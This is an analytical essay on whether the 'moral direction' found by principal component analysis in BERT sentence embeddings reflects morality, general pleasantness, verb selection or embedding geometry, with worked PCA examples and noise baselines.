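# Moral directions found by principal component analysis in sentence embeddings, and whether they are artefacts

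## The claim, and how principal component analysis produces an axis

A moral direction is a line through the numerical space in which a language model represents text, with descriptions of right actions towards one end and of wrong actions towards the other. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) put each of some sixty verbs, such as *smile*, *help*, *steal* and *murder*, into questions like "Should I steal?". They used a language model to turn the questions into vectors (lists of numbers) and computed the direction along which those vectors differed most. Friendly verbs lay at one end and violent ones at the other. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) named this direction the MoralDirection and reported that positions along it agreed well with people's yes-or-no answers to the same questions.

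The language model was BERT, which Google had trained on books and the English Wikipedia to fill in missing words. Nobody had trained it to judge conduct, so if one of its directions sorts actions into right and wrong, the sorting presumably comes from the text. Schramowski and colleagues interpret it as a trace of the norms of the people who wrote that text. They do not claim that the model understands morality, and they warn against taking its scores as advice. A sceptic can answer that principal component analysis (PCA) would have produced an axis anyway, because it returns a leading direction for practically any set of vectors, and that the researchers picked the words.

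### From a verb to a vector

An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of text. The program that produces embeddings, called an encoder, places texts with related meanings close together and unrelated ones far apart. Older encoders such as Word2Vec store one fixed vector per word, while BERT gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it. In BERT, *kill* therefore has a different vector in "kill time" than in "kill people".

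A sentence therefore comes out of BERT as a row of vectors, but comparing sentences requires a single vector for each. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, average the row by default. They also tried taking the largest value in each position across the row, and using only the vector of a special marker. They then trained the encoder further so that the angle between two sentence vectors would reflect how similar the sentences are in meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. One version of this training uses three sentences at a time and adjusts the encoder so that the first lies nearer to a related sentence than to an unrelated one. This training partly determines which sentences end up far apart, and PCA works only from the distances between sentence vectors.

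Schramowski and colleagues used ten templates, which are fixed sentences with a gap for the verb, such as "Should I ...?", "Is it allowed to ...?", "Is it polite to ...?" and "Is it good behaviour to ...?". For each verb, they embedded all ten questions and averaged the vectors to get one vector per verb.

The vector of verb v in template t can be written as a_t + b_v + c_tv, where a_t comes from the template, b_v is what the verb contributes in any sentence, and c_tv arises only from combining this verb with this template. The average over templates is ā + b_v + c̄_v. Subtracting the mean over verbs removes ā, which is the same for every verb, but c̄_v remains. All ten templates are questions about whether an action is permitted or commendable, so c̄_v includes the effect of that kind of question on the verb's representation. The researchers chose the question form deliberately, to emphasise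 the moral direction. They could then use the direction to score bare verbs without reducing agreement with human answers, but they had derived it from the questions.

### What the method computes

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give the standard derivation. Take n verbs, each with a vector x_i of d numbers.

1. Compute the mean vector x̄ and subtract it from every x_i. This is centring.
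2. Form the covariance matrix S = Σ (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ / (n − 1). Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other cells hold the degree to which two coordinates rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S, the unit vectors w for which Sw = λw for some number λ, the eigenvalue.
4. Sort them by eigenvalue. The one with the largest is the first component (PC1).

Eigenvectors come into it because the variance of the data along a unit vector w is wᵀSw. To make that as large as possible while w keeps length 1, one maximises wᵀSw − λ(wᵀw − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives Sw = λw, and multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that the variance along w is λ itself. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so the variance share of the first component is

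λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d).

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to do the sum by hand. The vectors in this table are invented.

| Verb | Vector | After centring | Score on PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | (9, 5) | (3, 1) | 2.83 |
| thank | (7, 7) | (1, 3) | 2.83 |
| travel | (6, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| steal | (3, 3) | (−3, −1) | −2.83 |
| harm | (5, 1) | (−1, −3) | −2.83 |

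The mean is (6, 4). After centring, the squares of each coordinate add up to 20, and the products of the two coordinates add up to 12. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a covariance matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), so the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8. The perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 2. The first component therefore accounts for 8/10, or 80 per cent, of the variance.

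The score of a new phrase is the projection of its centred vector onto the first component, given by the dot product (u − x̄)·w. If "return a wallet" has the vector (8, 5), its centred vector is (2, 1) and its score is 3/√2, about 2.12. Schramowski and colleagues divide every score by the largest absolute score, which in their data belongs to "kill people", so that the results lie between −1 and 1. In this example the divisor is 2.83, so "return a wallet" gets 0.75.

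Zero on this scale is the average score of the seed verbs, the words used to compute the direction, so a "neutral" phrase is neutral only relative to those verbs. The formula in the 2021 paper multiplies the phrase's vector by the direction without explicitly subtracting the seed average first. Omitting that subtraction would add the same constant to every score, which would not change rankings or correlations but would move the border between what the paper calls Dos and Don'ts.

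Suppose we add two verbs to the invented set, *sprint* at (10, 0) and *doze* at (2, 8). The mean stays at (6, 4). The variance is now 5.33 along the old axis and 12 along (1, −1)/√2, so (1, −1)/√2 becomes the first component, with 69 per cent of the variance, and the old axis becomes the second, with 31 per cent. On the new first component, *sprint* scores 5.66 and *doze* scores −5.66, while *help* and *harm* both score 1.41. The vectors of *help* and *harm* have not changed, and they still differ along the second component.

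### Where the labels come in

PCA is an unsupervised method, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as having inputs but no corresponding outputs to learn from. The calculation above doesn't use the words "right" or "wrong", so the five vectors in the table would produce the same axis even if they represented something unrelated to morality.

Even the sign of the axis is arbitrary. If w satisfies Sw = λw, so does −w, and Jolliffe and Cadima note that only the relative signs and sizes of the scores are meaningful. Someone therefore has to look at the words and decide which end to call good. The good end is negative in the 2019 results, where *welcome* scores −7.9, but the 2021 paper puts it at +1.

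The choice of words built a contrast between pleasant and unpleasant verbs into the data before PCA was applied. Schramowski and colleagues took the general idea from work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on gender bias, which applied PCA to the differences between paired words that people had already labelled as male and female. Schramowski and colleagues found such pairs hard to define for actions, so they chose sets of positive, neutral and negative verbs instead. The supplement lists 64 verbs, although the methods section gives the number as 54. By a simple count, the list opens with 24 pleasant verbs, from *smile* to *care*, followed by 24 unpleasant ones, from *harm* to *traumatize*. The last 16 range from *eat* and *travel* to *steal* and *lie*.

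The contrast between the seed verbs may also be one of pleasantness rather than morality. Earlier work by the same group had searched a vocabulary for verbs whose vectors lay close to a list of pleasant words and far from a list of unpleasant ones, or the reverse. The pleasant list includes *rainbow*, *vacation* and *diamond*, and the unpleasant one includes *cancer*, *poverty* and *vomit*. None of these words describes conduct. Of the 24 pleasant seed verbs, 15 are among the fifty most pleasant verbs found by this search, and 13 of the 24 unpleasant ones are among the fifty most unpleasant. Schramowski and colleagues checked both lists of fifty against AFINN, a lexicon that rates how pleasant or unpleasant words are (their valence) from −5 to 5. The words that AFINN covers averaged 2.34 and −2.37. The researchers took this as confirmation that they had found Dos and Don'ts, but it confirms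 at least as directly that they had found pleasant and unpleasant words.

### What a large first component licenses

PCA always returns a first component unless all the vectors are identical. Because n centred vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions, this component accounts for at least 1/(n − 1) of the variance. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) notes that PCA gives an answer for any data set, with no settings to adjust and no regard for where the data came from. He considers this both a strength and a weakness. He also says the method assumes that directions of large variance hold the interesting structure, and he calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. In one of his examples, the angle of a Ferris wheel fully describes a rider's motion, but PCA fails to recover the angle because the rider's path is not a straight line.

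Even a very large variance share does not settle what a plot of the components shows. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate PCA with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. Two components hold about 95 per cent of the variance, and the plot shows a compact cluster that they link to one species. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) re-analysed the same teeth with methods that can follow curved shapes and found a ring with no evident clusters. There is some reason to doubt the ring too, because it shows up clearly with cosine distance, which ignores the length of each vector. Any cloud of points that lies near a plane and surrounds its own centre will look something like a ring once length is ignored. Still, two analysts can agree on the variance share to within a couple of per cent and disagree about what the plot shows.

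There are three separate claims about the moral direction. The first is that the axis exists, in the sense that the seed vectors vary much more along one direction than along the others. The second is that the axis is predictive, so that people approve of the phrases with higher scores. The third and most ambitious is that the axis is specific to morality, and that no other label would fit it equally well.

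In 2019 Schramowski and colleagues reported that the top component explained most of the variance, and concluded from this alone that it represented the moral direction. The 2021 paper is more careful. It adds two studies of human answers and checks that the next two components do not correlate with those answers. This is real evidence that the top component predicts human answers, but little evidence that it is specific to morality, because a scale of pure pleasantness would also put *murder* low and *hug* high. A moral scale would differ from a pleasantness scale on disagreeable acts that may well be right, such as apologising or giving evidence against a friend, and on agreeable acts that are wrong.

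### Four readings and what they predict

Four explanations of the axis are in play.

The moral-structure reading is that the encoder has learned from text which actions people condemn, and that the first component of a suitable set of verbs shows this. The valence reading is that the axis is a general scale from good to bad, on which a murder and a toothache both score low. The selection reading is that the researchers supplied two opposed groups of words and PCA returned that opposition. Finally, the axis may be a property of the embeddings that would show up with any words. Anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, could have that effect.

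One can distinguish these interpretations by rerunning the analysis with different words and measuring the new first component's share of the variance, how well it predicts moral ratings, and its angle to the old axis.

| Reading | Random verbs | Pleasant and unpleasant words that describe no conduct | Phrases on an unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral structure | An axis that sorts actions morally, though perhaps not in first place | An axis at a wide angle to the moral one, with poor prediction | No prediction of moral ratings |
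| Valence | Prediction that grows with the spread of pleasantness among the verbs | Nearly the original axis, with prediction about as good | No prediction if the phrases are equally bland |
| Selection | A smaller share, and prediction that changes from draw to draw | A large share, since the set again has two camps | A large share if the phrases form two camps, such as tools and weather |
| Property of embeddings | A similar share and much the same axis | The same again | The same again |

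More than one row can be true at once. In particular, the selection reading and the moral-structure reading are compatible, because picking opposed verbs may lift a real moral difference into the first component. In the invented example with *sprint* and *doze*, the choice of verbs instead pushed such a difference down to the second component. So if random verbs produce a first component unrelated to moral ratings, that is evidence against morality dominating the space, but hardly any evidence against the space containing moral information. Testing for that information requires searching the lower components as well, or scoring the random verbs on the original axis.

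The templates also make the random-verb column harder to interpret. When randomly drawn verbs are put into "Is it polite to ...?" or "Is it good behaviour to ...?", their embeddings still contain the c̄_v term, which reflects a question about approval. If an axis from such a set predicts moral ratings, the questions may be part of the reason. A better control would also put the same verbs into a neutral template, such as "Yesterday I had to ...", and compare the two axes.

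## Observational evidence that the axis tracks human moral ratings

The best reason to take the MoralDirection seriously is that its scores correlate with people's moral ratings. In a 2022 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Schramowski and colleagues compared scores on the first component with human answers and found correlations of r = 0.78 for 29 students and r = 0.79 for 234 online participants. They computed the axis without any human ratings, so they cannot have fitted it to the answers. But they did choose both the verbs that define the axis and the phrases that people rated, and they based both choices on the same ranked list of verbs.

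### Where the verbs came from

The ranking comes from the group's earlier search for pleasant and unpleasant verbs. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, took about 20,000 verbs from a Word2Vec vocabulary trained on Google News and gave each verb w the score

s(w) = (average cosine between w and a list of positive words) − (average cosine between w and a list of negative words).

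The fifty verbs with the highest scores became the Dos and the fifty with the lowest became the Don'ts, without anyone rating the conduct the verbs describe.

The positive and negative words came from four earlier studies that used the Implicit Association Test, in which researchers infer people's attitudes from how quickly they sort words into categories. One of these studies had tested, among other things, whether people prefer flowers to insects, so the words had to convey goodness and badness in a very general sense. In the appendix to their 2019 preprint, Schramowski and colleagues describe the lists as defining "pleasant and unpleasant associations". Jentzsch and colleagues say that any two word sets that define a concept of interest would work in the same formula. They called the results Dos and Don'ts because they expected them to reflect social norms.

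Some of the results match human moral ratings and some don't. The Dos include *brunch*, *picnic*, *sightsee* and *twinkle*, and the Don'ts include *underquote*, *miscount*, *suppurate* and *exculpate*. Jentzsch and colleagues accept that exculpating people, or clearing them of blame, is not bad behaviour, and explain that the word is related to wrongdoing. That is surely right, but it means that a verb can become a Don't because newspapers use it near words about wrongdoing.

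If a verb is in one of the two word lists, its score includes its similarity to itself. The positive list has 46 words and a word's cosine with itself is 1, so this match contributes 1/46, or about 0.022, of *hug*'s score of 0.115. For *murder*, it accounts for about 0.018 of a score of −0.114. Jentzsch and colleagues do not mention excluding such matches. The amounts are modest, and both verbs would probably have ranked near the ends without them. Still, by a simple count, 17 of the 100 Dos and Don'ts and 12 of the 64 eventual seed verbs were already in the lists that defined the search.

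The last sixteen seed verbs of the MoralDirection, which include *steal* and *lie*, are presumably the neutral actions that Schramowski and colleagues added to verbs from this ranking. If so, they added two of the most ordinary moral wrongs as neutral actions. The ranking had left out both verbs, though it put *miscount* among the worst fifty.

### From yes-or-no answers to a direction

The Moral Choice Machine scores actions without PCA. It takes the vector q of a question, such as "Should I murder people?", and computes cos(yes, q) − cos(no, q), where yes and no are the vectors of two opposite answers. The score is the average of this difference over the ten question templates that the MoralDirection later used. Jentzsch and colleagues used the older Universal Sentence Encoder, and their scores for the 100 Dos and Don'ts correlated at 0.73 with the original ranking by association. The correlation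 rose to 0.88 when Schramowski and colleagues substituted Sentence-BERT.

These figures involve no human judgement of any action. Encoders trained on different texts put much the same verbs on the same side, which is decent evidence that the contrast, whatever it is, is widespread in written English. All 100 verbs come from the two ends of the ranking, and leaving out the middle usually raises a correlation. The sign of a score also doesn't separate the Dos from the Don'ts. The Dos averaged −0.007 and the Don'ts −0.369, so the typical Do was about equally close to "yes" and "no", and the border between the groups was near −0.2.

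The method had more trouble with longer phrases. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020), a journal version of the earlier work, reports that "kill time" correctly scored above "kill people". But "torture prisoners" and "torture myself" came out among the Dos, while "trust humans" and "pursue the truth" were among the most negative phrases. "Eat meat" and "be vegetarian" were both negative. The researchers pointed out most of these oddities. They also suggested, somewhat optimistically, that "torture myself" might have scored well because people admire athletes who put themselves through physical torture.

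Schramowski and colleagues replaced the pair of answers with PCA. The 2016 gender study that inspired this step, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, worked with differences between paired words. Subtracting one word in a pair from the other cancels much of what they have in common, so the difference between *he* and *she* is mostly gender. Schramowski and colleagues had no pairs to subtract, so their data still contain every difference between hugging and slandering, including the physical difference between using one's arms and using words.

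Bolukbasi and colleagues had found one component far larger than the others. For the MoralDirection, Schramowski and colleagues report that the first component explains 25.64 per cent of the variance, which they call "the majority". It is the largest single share, but the other components account for nearly three quarters of the variance. The researchers acknowledge that the figure could be seen as low, and they base their argument on the human answers instead.

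### The two rating studies

The students, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, answered yes or no to 117 questions. Of these, 23 were about a single action, such as "kill" or "love", and 82 put an action in context, as in "kill time" or "love my parents". The other 12 used *be*, *become* or *have*, which mean little without context. For each question, the researchers rescaled the proportion of yes answers to run from −1 (all no) to 1 (all yes).

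For the second study, they recruited 282 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped those who failed control questions or gave the same answer nearly every time. The remaining 234 came from ten countries, with the largest groups in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only five lived in Africa. The correlation held up in this group, which counts in favour of the axis because these participants are much more varied than 29 students in one German city.

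The online participants answered the same questions, however, so the second study tests the axis on new people but not on new phrases. Treating the 117 phrases as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.70 to 0.84 around 0.78. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the phrases share a verb. By a simple count, the supplement lists 107 phrases, which use only 24 verbs.

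Schramowski and colleagues also correlated the second and third components with the human scores and got 0.03 and −0.01. This rules out the idea that any prominent component of these vectors would have predicted the scores. The result is weaker than it looks, though, because scores on different components are uncorrelated across the seed verbs, and the squared correlations of uncorrelated predictors with the same outcome cannot add up to more than 1. The first component accounts for 0.78², or 0.61, which leaves at most 0.39 for all the others combined. This limit is only approximate here because the rated phrases are not exactly the seed verbs. The same limit would apply if the first component measured pleasantness and correlated equally well with the human scores.

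Context obviously affects people's moral judgements, as "kill time" shows, but the study's test of this can be set aside because it would have come out positive almost regardless. The researchers took the absolute difference between the rating of each phrase and that of its bare verb, and tested whether these differences exceeded zero. Absolute differences are never negative, so any noise in the ratings pushes them above zero. They used Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Their total of 2,278 is exactly 1 + 2 + … + 67, the largest total that 67 non-zero differences can give.

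### How much of the agreement comes from the design

Of the 107 listed phrases, 19 are bare seed verbs and 84 are seed verbs with some context. The other four use *acknowledge*, which is not a seed verb. Most of the rated phrases therefore contain a verb that had already helped to define the axis.

The researchers chose the single actions for the rating study from the same ranking that had supplied most of the seeds. They took five highly positive verbs, five highly negative ones and 13 from in between, which guaranteed a spread. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, but when people say yes to *smile* and no to *torture*, their answers count as evidence for the axis even though the ranking had already supplied that contrast.

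Choosing extreme items also raises a correlation directly. Suppose that the axis correlates with approval at r across ordinary verbs, and that someone draws a test set in which the axis scores are spread u times as widely. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the test set is

r′ = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

With r = 0.5 and u = 2, r′ is 0.76, so the 0.78 might not hold for ordinary verbs. Nobody has measured u for these phrases, so the example doesn't establish that the true figure is 0.5. When the researchers computed the axis from random verbs instead, it agreed with the same ratings only moderately or not at all.

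The human scores also fall into two clusters. Of the 26 example phrases in the main text, only "killing time" and "having a gun to defend myself" have online ratings between −0.3 and 0.3. The correlation r therefore mostly measures whether the axis puts a phrase in the correct cluster. For example, suppose everybody approves of half the phrases and rejects the other half, and the axis scores average m and −m in the two groups, with a standard deviation of s within each. The correlation is then m / √(m² + s²), which reaches 0.78 when m is 1.25 times s. The axis could reach that value without ranking any pair of phrases correctly within either group.

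The examples show some sign of this. Ten of them have online ratings of 0.8 or 0.9, meaning almost everyone approves, but their axis scores range from −0.6 to 0.8. Schramowski and colleagues make the related concession that the scores of positive and negative actions are difficult to predict.

The participants may also have been rating more than morality. "Should I steal money?" is a moral question, but "Should I have savings?" is mostly a request for financial advice. The students gave savings 1.0, higher than the 0.8 they gave to helping old people. Eating scored 0.8 with the students and 0.9 online. A yes to these questions can mean that something is right, sensible, healthy or simply nice, and participants had no way to say which. The human ratings may therefore partly measure general desirability, and an axis of pleasantness would match them for the same reason that a moral axis would.

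### Where the scores go wrong

The errors are more informative than the correlation because they show what the axis does when moral judgement and word association differ. These examples are from the main text of the 2021 paper.

| Phrase | Axis score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my guests | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
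| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

"Eating meat" has the same axis score as "stealing", although the online participants overwhelmingly approved of eating meat and the students were evenly split. "Helping old people" scores 0.1, below "killing time" and well below "helping" on its own. If BERT had absorbed a vegetarian's morality, that could explain the score for eating meat, but it's hard to think of a moral outlook that rates helping old people below helping in general. That lower score makes more sense if *old* has slightly unpleasant associations, although the study has no test that would confirm this.

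In the 2019 preprint, Schramowski and colleagues report similar cases, using a nearly identical seed list but an axis on which higher scores are worse. "Eat dirt" (5.40) and "steal other's work" (5.46) scored almost the same. "Kill a killer" scored worse than *kill* alone. "Travel to Germany" (3.00) scored worse than "lie to a friend" (2.34), which the researchers thought might reflect historical material in Wikipedia. However, *steal* scored 5.15, among the violent verbs, even though it had apparently entered the seed list as a neutral action. This slightly supports the moral reading, though *waste* scored 5.28, which weakens that support somewhat.

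The axis appears to register more than the verb. In 16 of the 26 examples, the researchers added context to an action that also appears without it. Comparing the change in the axis score with the change in the human rating removes the effect of the verb's own score. The two changes correlate at about 0.71, calculated from the rounded figures and the online ratings. Much of that correlation comes from three large shifts: "helping a thief" and "eating humans" move down, and "killing time" moves up. Without them the correlation is 0.43 across 13 phrases, which is too few to say much, especially as the researchers chose the examples. Even so, the result for "killing time" is impressive. Adding up the pleasantness of the separate words would hardly make *kill* acceptable, so the encoder must have picked up the idiom. "Helping a thief" is weaker evidence, because the word *thief* could lower the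 score even if the encoder had no grasp of why one shouldn't help.

Schramowski and colleagues also tried a method without seed verbs or PCA. They gave BERT sentences such as "Helping a thief is a ... behavior" and recorded its most probable words for the gap. The top word was *criminal* for stealing money and *good* for being a good person. But *criminal* also came first for apologising and for pursuing a career, and "harming animals" produced *common*, *social* and *natural*. In the supplement, the entries under *love* contain the sentences for *greet*, so "love my pet" has the results for "Greeting my pet". The method yields no score to correlate with the ratings. It offers some support for the idea that BERT associates crimes with condemnation, but little evidence that it makes finer moral distinctions.

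GPT-3, a larger text-generating model that the researchers could access only through a commercial interface, did better. They gave it two worked examples, one about killing and one about loving, then asked it the questions from the rating study. It matched the majority human answer 86.48 per cent of the time, compared with 53.98 per cent for random guessing. This suggests that a model can learn from text which actions people approve of, but it is not evidence for or against the claim that a single direction in BERT's embeddings holds that information.

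The researchers say they do not claim that the model understands morality, and they report that BERT sometimes mishandles negation, a serious weakness in a moral judge. They nevertheless conclude that embeddings retain "knowledge about deontological choices and even moral norms and values". This is consistent with their disclaimer, since a model can store information about norms without understanding them. But the disclaimer does not settle whether the stored information is specifically about norms.

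### New sentences and a toxicity filter

The strongest evidence in the study comes from sentences that the researchers didn't write. They took 966 pairs of statements from the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. Each pair consists of a statement and a slightly altered version that describes better or worse conduct. In one pair, the narrator shoots at a paper target 100 feet away in one statement and at a person standing there in the other. The better statement scored higher on the axis in 813 pairs (84.16 per cent), compared with the half expected from guessing. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

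Reused seed verbs cannot explain this result, because in many pairs both statements have the same verb, so the difference must come from the rest of the sentence. The result therefore adds considerable support for the claim that the axis is predictive.

Comparing two statements is easier than judging one, though. If scores for better and worse statements followed two normal distributions of equal width, and the two statements in each pair were independent, 84 per cent accuracy on pairs would correspond to about 76 per cent on single statements. Real pairs share most of their wording, which removes much irrelevant variation and probably widens the gap between the two accuracies.

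The alterations also tend to add unpleasant words. In another pair, one narrator hides during a game of hide and seek, and the other hides "because she was mad I had cheated on her". Counting unpleasant words would be enough to choose correctly here. Schramowski and colleagues do not report how a sentiment score, or an axis computed from random verbs, performs on the same 966 pairs. Without such a baseline, we cannot tell how much of the 34-point gain over guessing is related to morality.

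They then used the axis to filter the output of GPT-2, an earlier text generator. At each step GPT-2 proposes several possible next words. The filter scores the whole text with each candidate added and removes those that take the score below a threshold, but always keeps at least five. Without the filter, GPT-2 with the same settings produced at least one toxic continuation 71 per cent of the time on prompts that already leaned towards toxic language. With a threshold of zero, the figure fell to 31 per cent. With two existing methods for reducing toxicity, it was 49 and 58 per cent.

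This result is useful for engineering and shows that the direction works on text quite unlike "Should I steal?", but it's weak evidence about morality. The researchers measured toxicity with an automated tool that detects rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments, and a filter that favours pleasant words ought to reduce those. The output at the stricter threshold of 0.5 fits that explanation. Given an opening in which the speaker is nearly sure that someone was "being an", the filtered model continued with "angel in my life" and "honest person", which made the sentence nicer but hardly improved its moral content.

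### The second list of verbs

Schramowski and colleagues tested whether these results depend on the particular 64 verbs they used. They ran PCA again on 64 entirely different verbs from the earlier Dos and Don'ts, and the new first component correlated with the original at r = 0.92. With a partly overlapping list, the correlation was 0.95.

The paper does not specify whether the correlation of 0.92 is between the coordinates of the two directions or between the scores they assign. If it is between the coordinates, the directions are roughly 23 degrees apart. That would be very strong agreement, because two random directions in a space of about a thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In either case, the axis clearly does not depend on a few odd words such as *illegalize* or *traumatize*.

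But the researchers drew both lists from the two ends of the same ranking. Whether that ranking tracks pleasantness or morality, both lists contrast verbs high and low in that quality, so the two analyses should produce nearly the same axis. The correlation of 0.92 is therefore not evidence for one interpretation over the other.

To test whether the axis tracks morality or pleasantness, a replication would need a list of verbs that separates the two. Participants could choose verbs for actions that are wrong but not unpleasant to think about, such as *plagiarise* or *overcharge*, and verbs for actions that are right but unpleasant, such as *confess* or *testify*. If the first component of this list lay close to the original, with the wrong verbs at its bad end, pleasantness would be a poor explanation. If *confess* fell at the bad end and *plagiarise* nearer the middle, the axis would be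 tracking pleasantness.

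## How large a first component noise and word selection produce

A first component that explains 25.64 per cent of the variance is too large to be noise, but its size alone is poor evidence that it represents morality. Random numbers in place of BERT's vectors would give about 2.5 per cent. Embeddings of ordinary verbs give several times as much, because encoders spread their variance unevenly across directions, and choosing verbs from the two ends of a scale can then raise the share to the published figure.

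### Pure noise

If an encoder ignored meaning and gave each verb 1,024 independent random numbers (the length of a BERT-large vector), the true variance would be the same in every direction. *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue* (2008) uses this isotropic case as the null hypothesis for PCA.

PCA would still find a leading direction, because sixty-four points inevitably spread a little further in some directions than in others. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how far this can go. If n points have p independent coordinates of variance 1, and both numbers are large, the non-zero eigenvalues fill a band between

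(1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))².

The width of the band depends only on the ratio of coordinates to points. The eigenvalues are all close to 1, as they should be, when there are far more points than coordinates, but they are much too large and quite unequal when coordinates far outnumber points.

Centring 64 points leaves 63 independent ones, so n is 63 and p is 1,024, and the upper edge of the band is 25.3. That looks alarming for data with a true variance of 1 in every direction. But 63 points can vary along only 63 directions, and those directions have to hold the total variance of 1,024, which comes to about 16 each. The share of the first component is 25.3/1,024, or equivalently

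(1 + √(63/1,024))² / 63 ≈ 0.025.

If the variance were split equally among 63 directions, each would account for 1.6 per cent. Noise raises the first component's share to only about one and a half times that.

The law is exact only in the limit of infinitely many points and coordinates, but it should be a good guide here. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, note that the largest eigenvalue of pure noise converges to the edge of the band. Soshnikov, in *A note on universality of the distribution of the largest eigenvalues*, proves an upper bound equal to that edge plus a small correction. The data here have far more coordinates (1,024) than points (63), but El Karoui (2008), in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance*, showed that the standard results hold even when the ratio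 of coordinates to points grows without limit, and found the approximation reasonable when one of the two numbers is small. Johnstone's formula for the chance variation near the edge gives an average top share of about 2.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 percentage points, so chance variation in pure noise cannot explain a share of 25.64 per cent.

The noise figure depends heavily on the number of phrases. If the seed set had 54 verbs, as the methods section of the 2021 paper states, the figure would be 2.8 per cent. It would be 13 per cent with ten phrases and 28 per cent with five, so a variance share is hard to interpret without knowing how many phrases went into it. The calculation also assumes that the points are independent. Noise in which neighbouring points resemble each other can produce large components and curved patterns in PCA plots.

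The seed verbs therefore have a real dominant direction, but this test is very easy to pass. Under the noise model, *hug* is no closer to *kiss* than to *murder*, so any encoder that had learned anything about English would pass. Parallel analysis, a common test that compares each component with those of random data, is just as easy to pass if the random data are isotropic.

### What centring removes from real embeddings

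The literature often uses "anisotropy" for two different properties of embeddings. The vectors may all point in roughly the same direction, or they may differ from one another mainly along a few directions. Centring removes the common direction but doesn't change how the vectors differ from one another.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how strongly word vectors share a common direction by averaging the cosine similarity of randomly chosen words. The average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. It was above 0 in every layer of BERT and GPT-2, and close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh describes the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

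Each vector x in such a cone is the sum of a common mean μ and a remainder. If all the vectors have length 1, the average cosine between random pairs is ‖μ‖², the squared length of the mean. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated μ for 38 current embedding models from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences each. For the multilingual model E5-large-instruct, the mean has length 0.85, so random sentences have an average cosine of about 0.72. The mean hardly depended on the sentences' topic or language. Recomputing it from ten languages instead of English alone moved its direction by only 13 degrees.

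Without centring, the mean embedding would dominate PCA. In E5-large-instruct, the mean accounts for 72 per cent of the embeddings' average squared length, so an uncentred first component would account for at least that share whatever the sentences were about. Ren and colleagues found that the uncentred first component matched the mean almost exactly in four of five models. After centring, the first component was a different direction, with a cosine to the mean of 0.07 or less in three models, 0.27 in a fourth and 0.51 in the fifth.

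Ethayarajh also computed the share of variance in randomly chosen words that lies along their first component, as a baseline to subtract from other results. Such a baseline would suit the MoralDirection well, but the formula has no centring step, so the result includes the common mean and would be too high for comparison with an ordinary PCA.

Schramowski and colleagues almost certainly centred their vectors. Without centring, a first component that followed a large common mean would give nearly every phrase a score of the same sign, but the published scores run from −1 to 0.8. The narrow cone, the best-known form of anisotropy, therefore can't explain the 25.64 per cent.

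### What centring leaves behind

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied Word2Vec and other embeddings with one vector per word. The mean vector's length was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length. After they subtracted the mean, roughly ten of the 300 directions still had far more variance than the rest. A word's scores on the top two directions varied visibly with how common the word is.

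Word frequency could easily account for the largest share of the variation in a set of verbs that ranges from common ones like *help* to rarer ones like *traumatize*. It can't fully explain the MoralDirection, because *kill* and *smile* are both common verbs and lie at opposite ends. But it could plausibly be the first component of randomly drawn verbs.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, dominated the similarity of words in the later layers of four models, including BERT. They made the same distinction between an offset and a spread. A coordinate with a large but constant value raises every cosine without affecting which pairs are most similar, whereas one that varies widely can determine the ranking. To tell the two apart, they deleted the top coordinates and correlated the new similarities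 with the old. In BERT's next-to-last layer, the similarities left after deleting one coordinate accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones, compared with 99.8 per cent in Word2Vec.

The rogue coordinates correlated strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. The MoralDirection is partly protected from these influences because every verb goes into the same place in the same ten questions. Position and punctuation are therefore nearly constant across verbs, and centring removes most of their effect. A rare verb that BERT splits into several pieces would be an exception.

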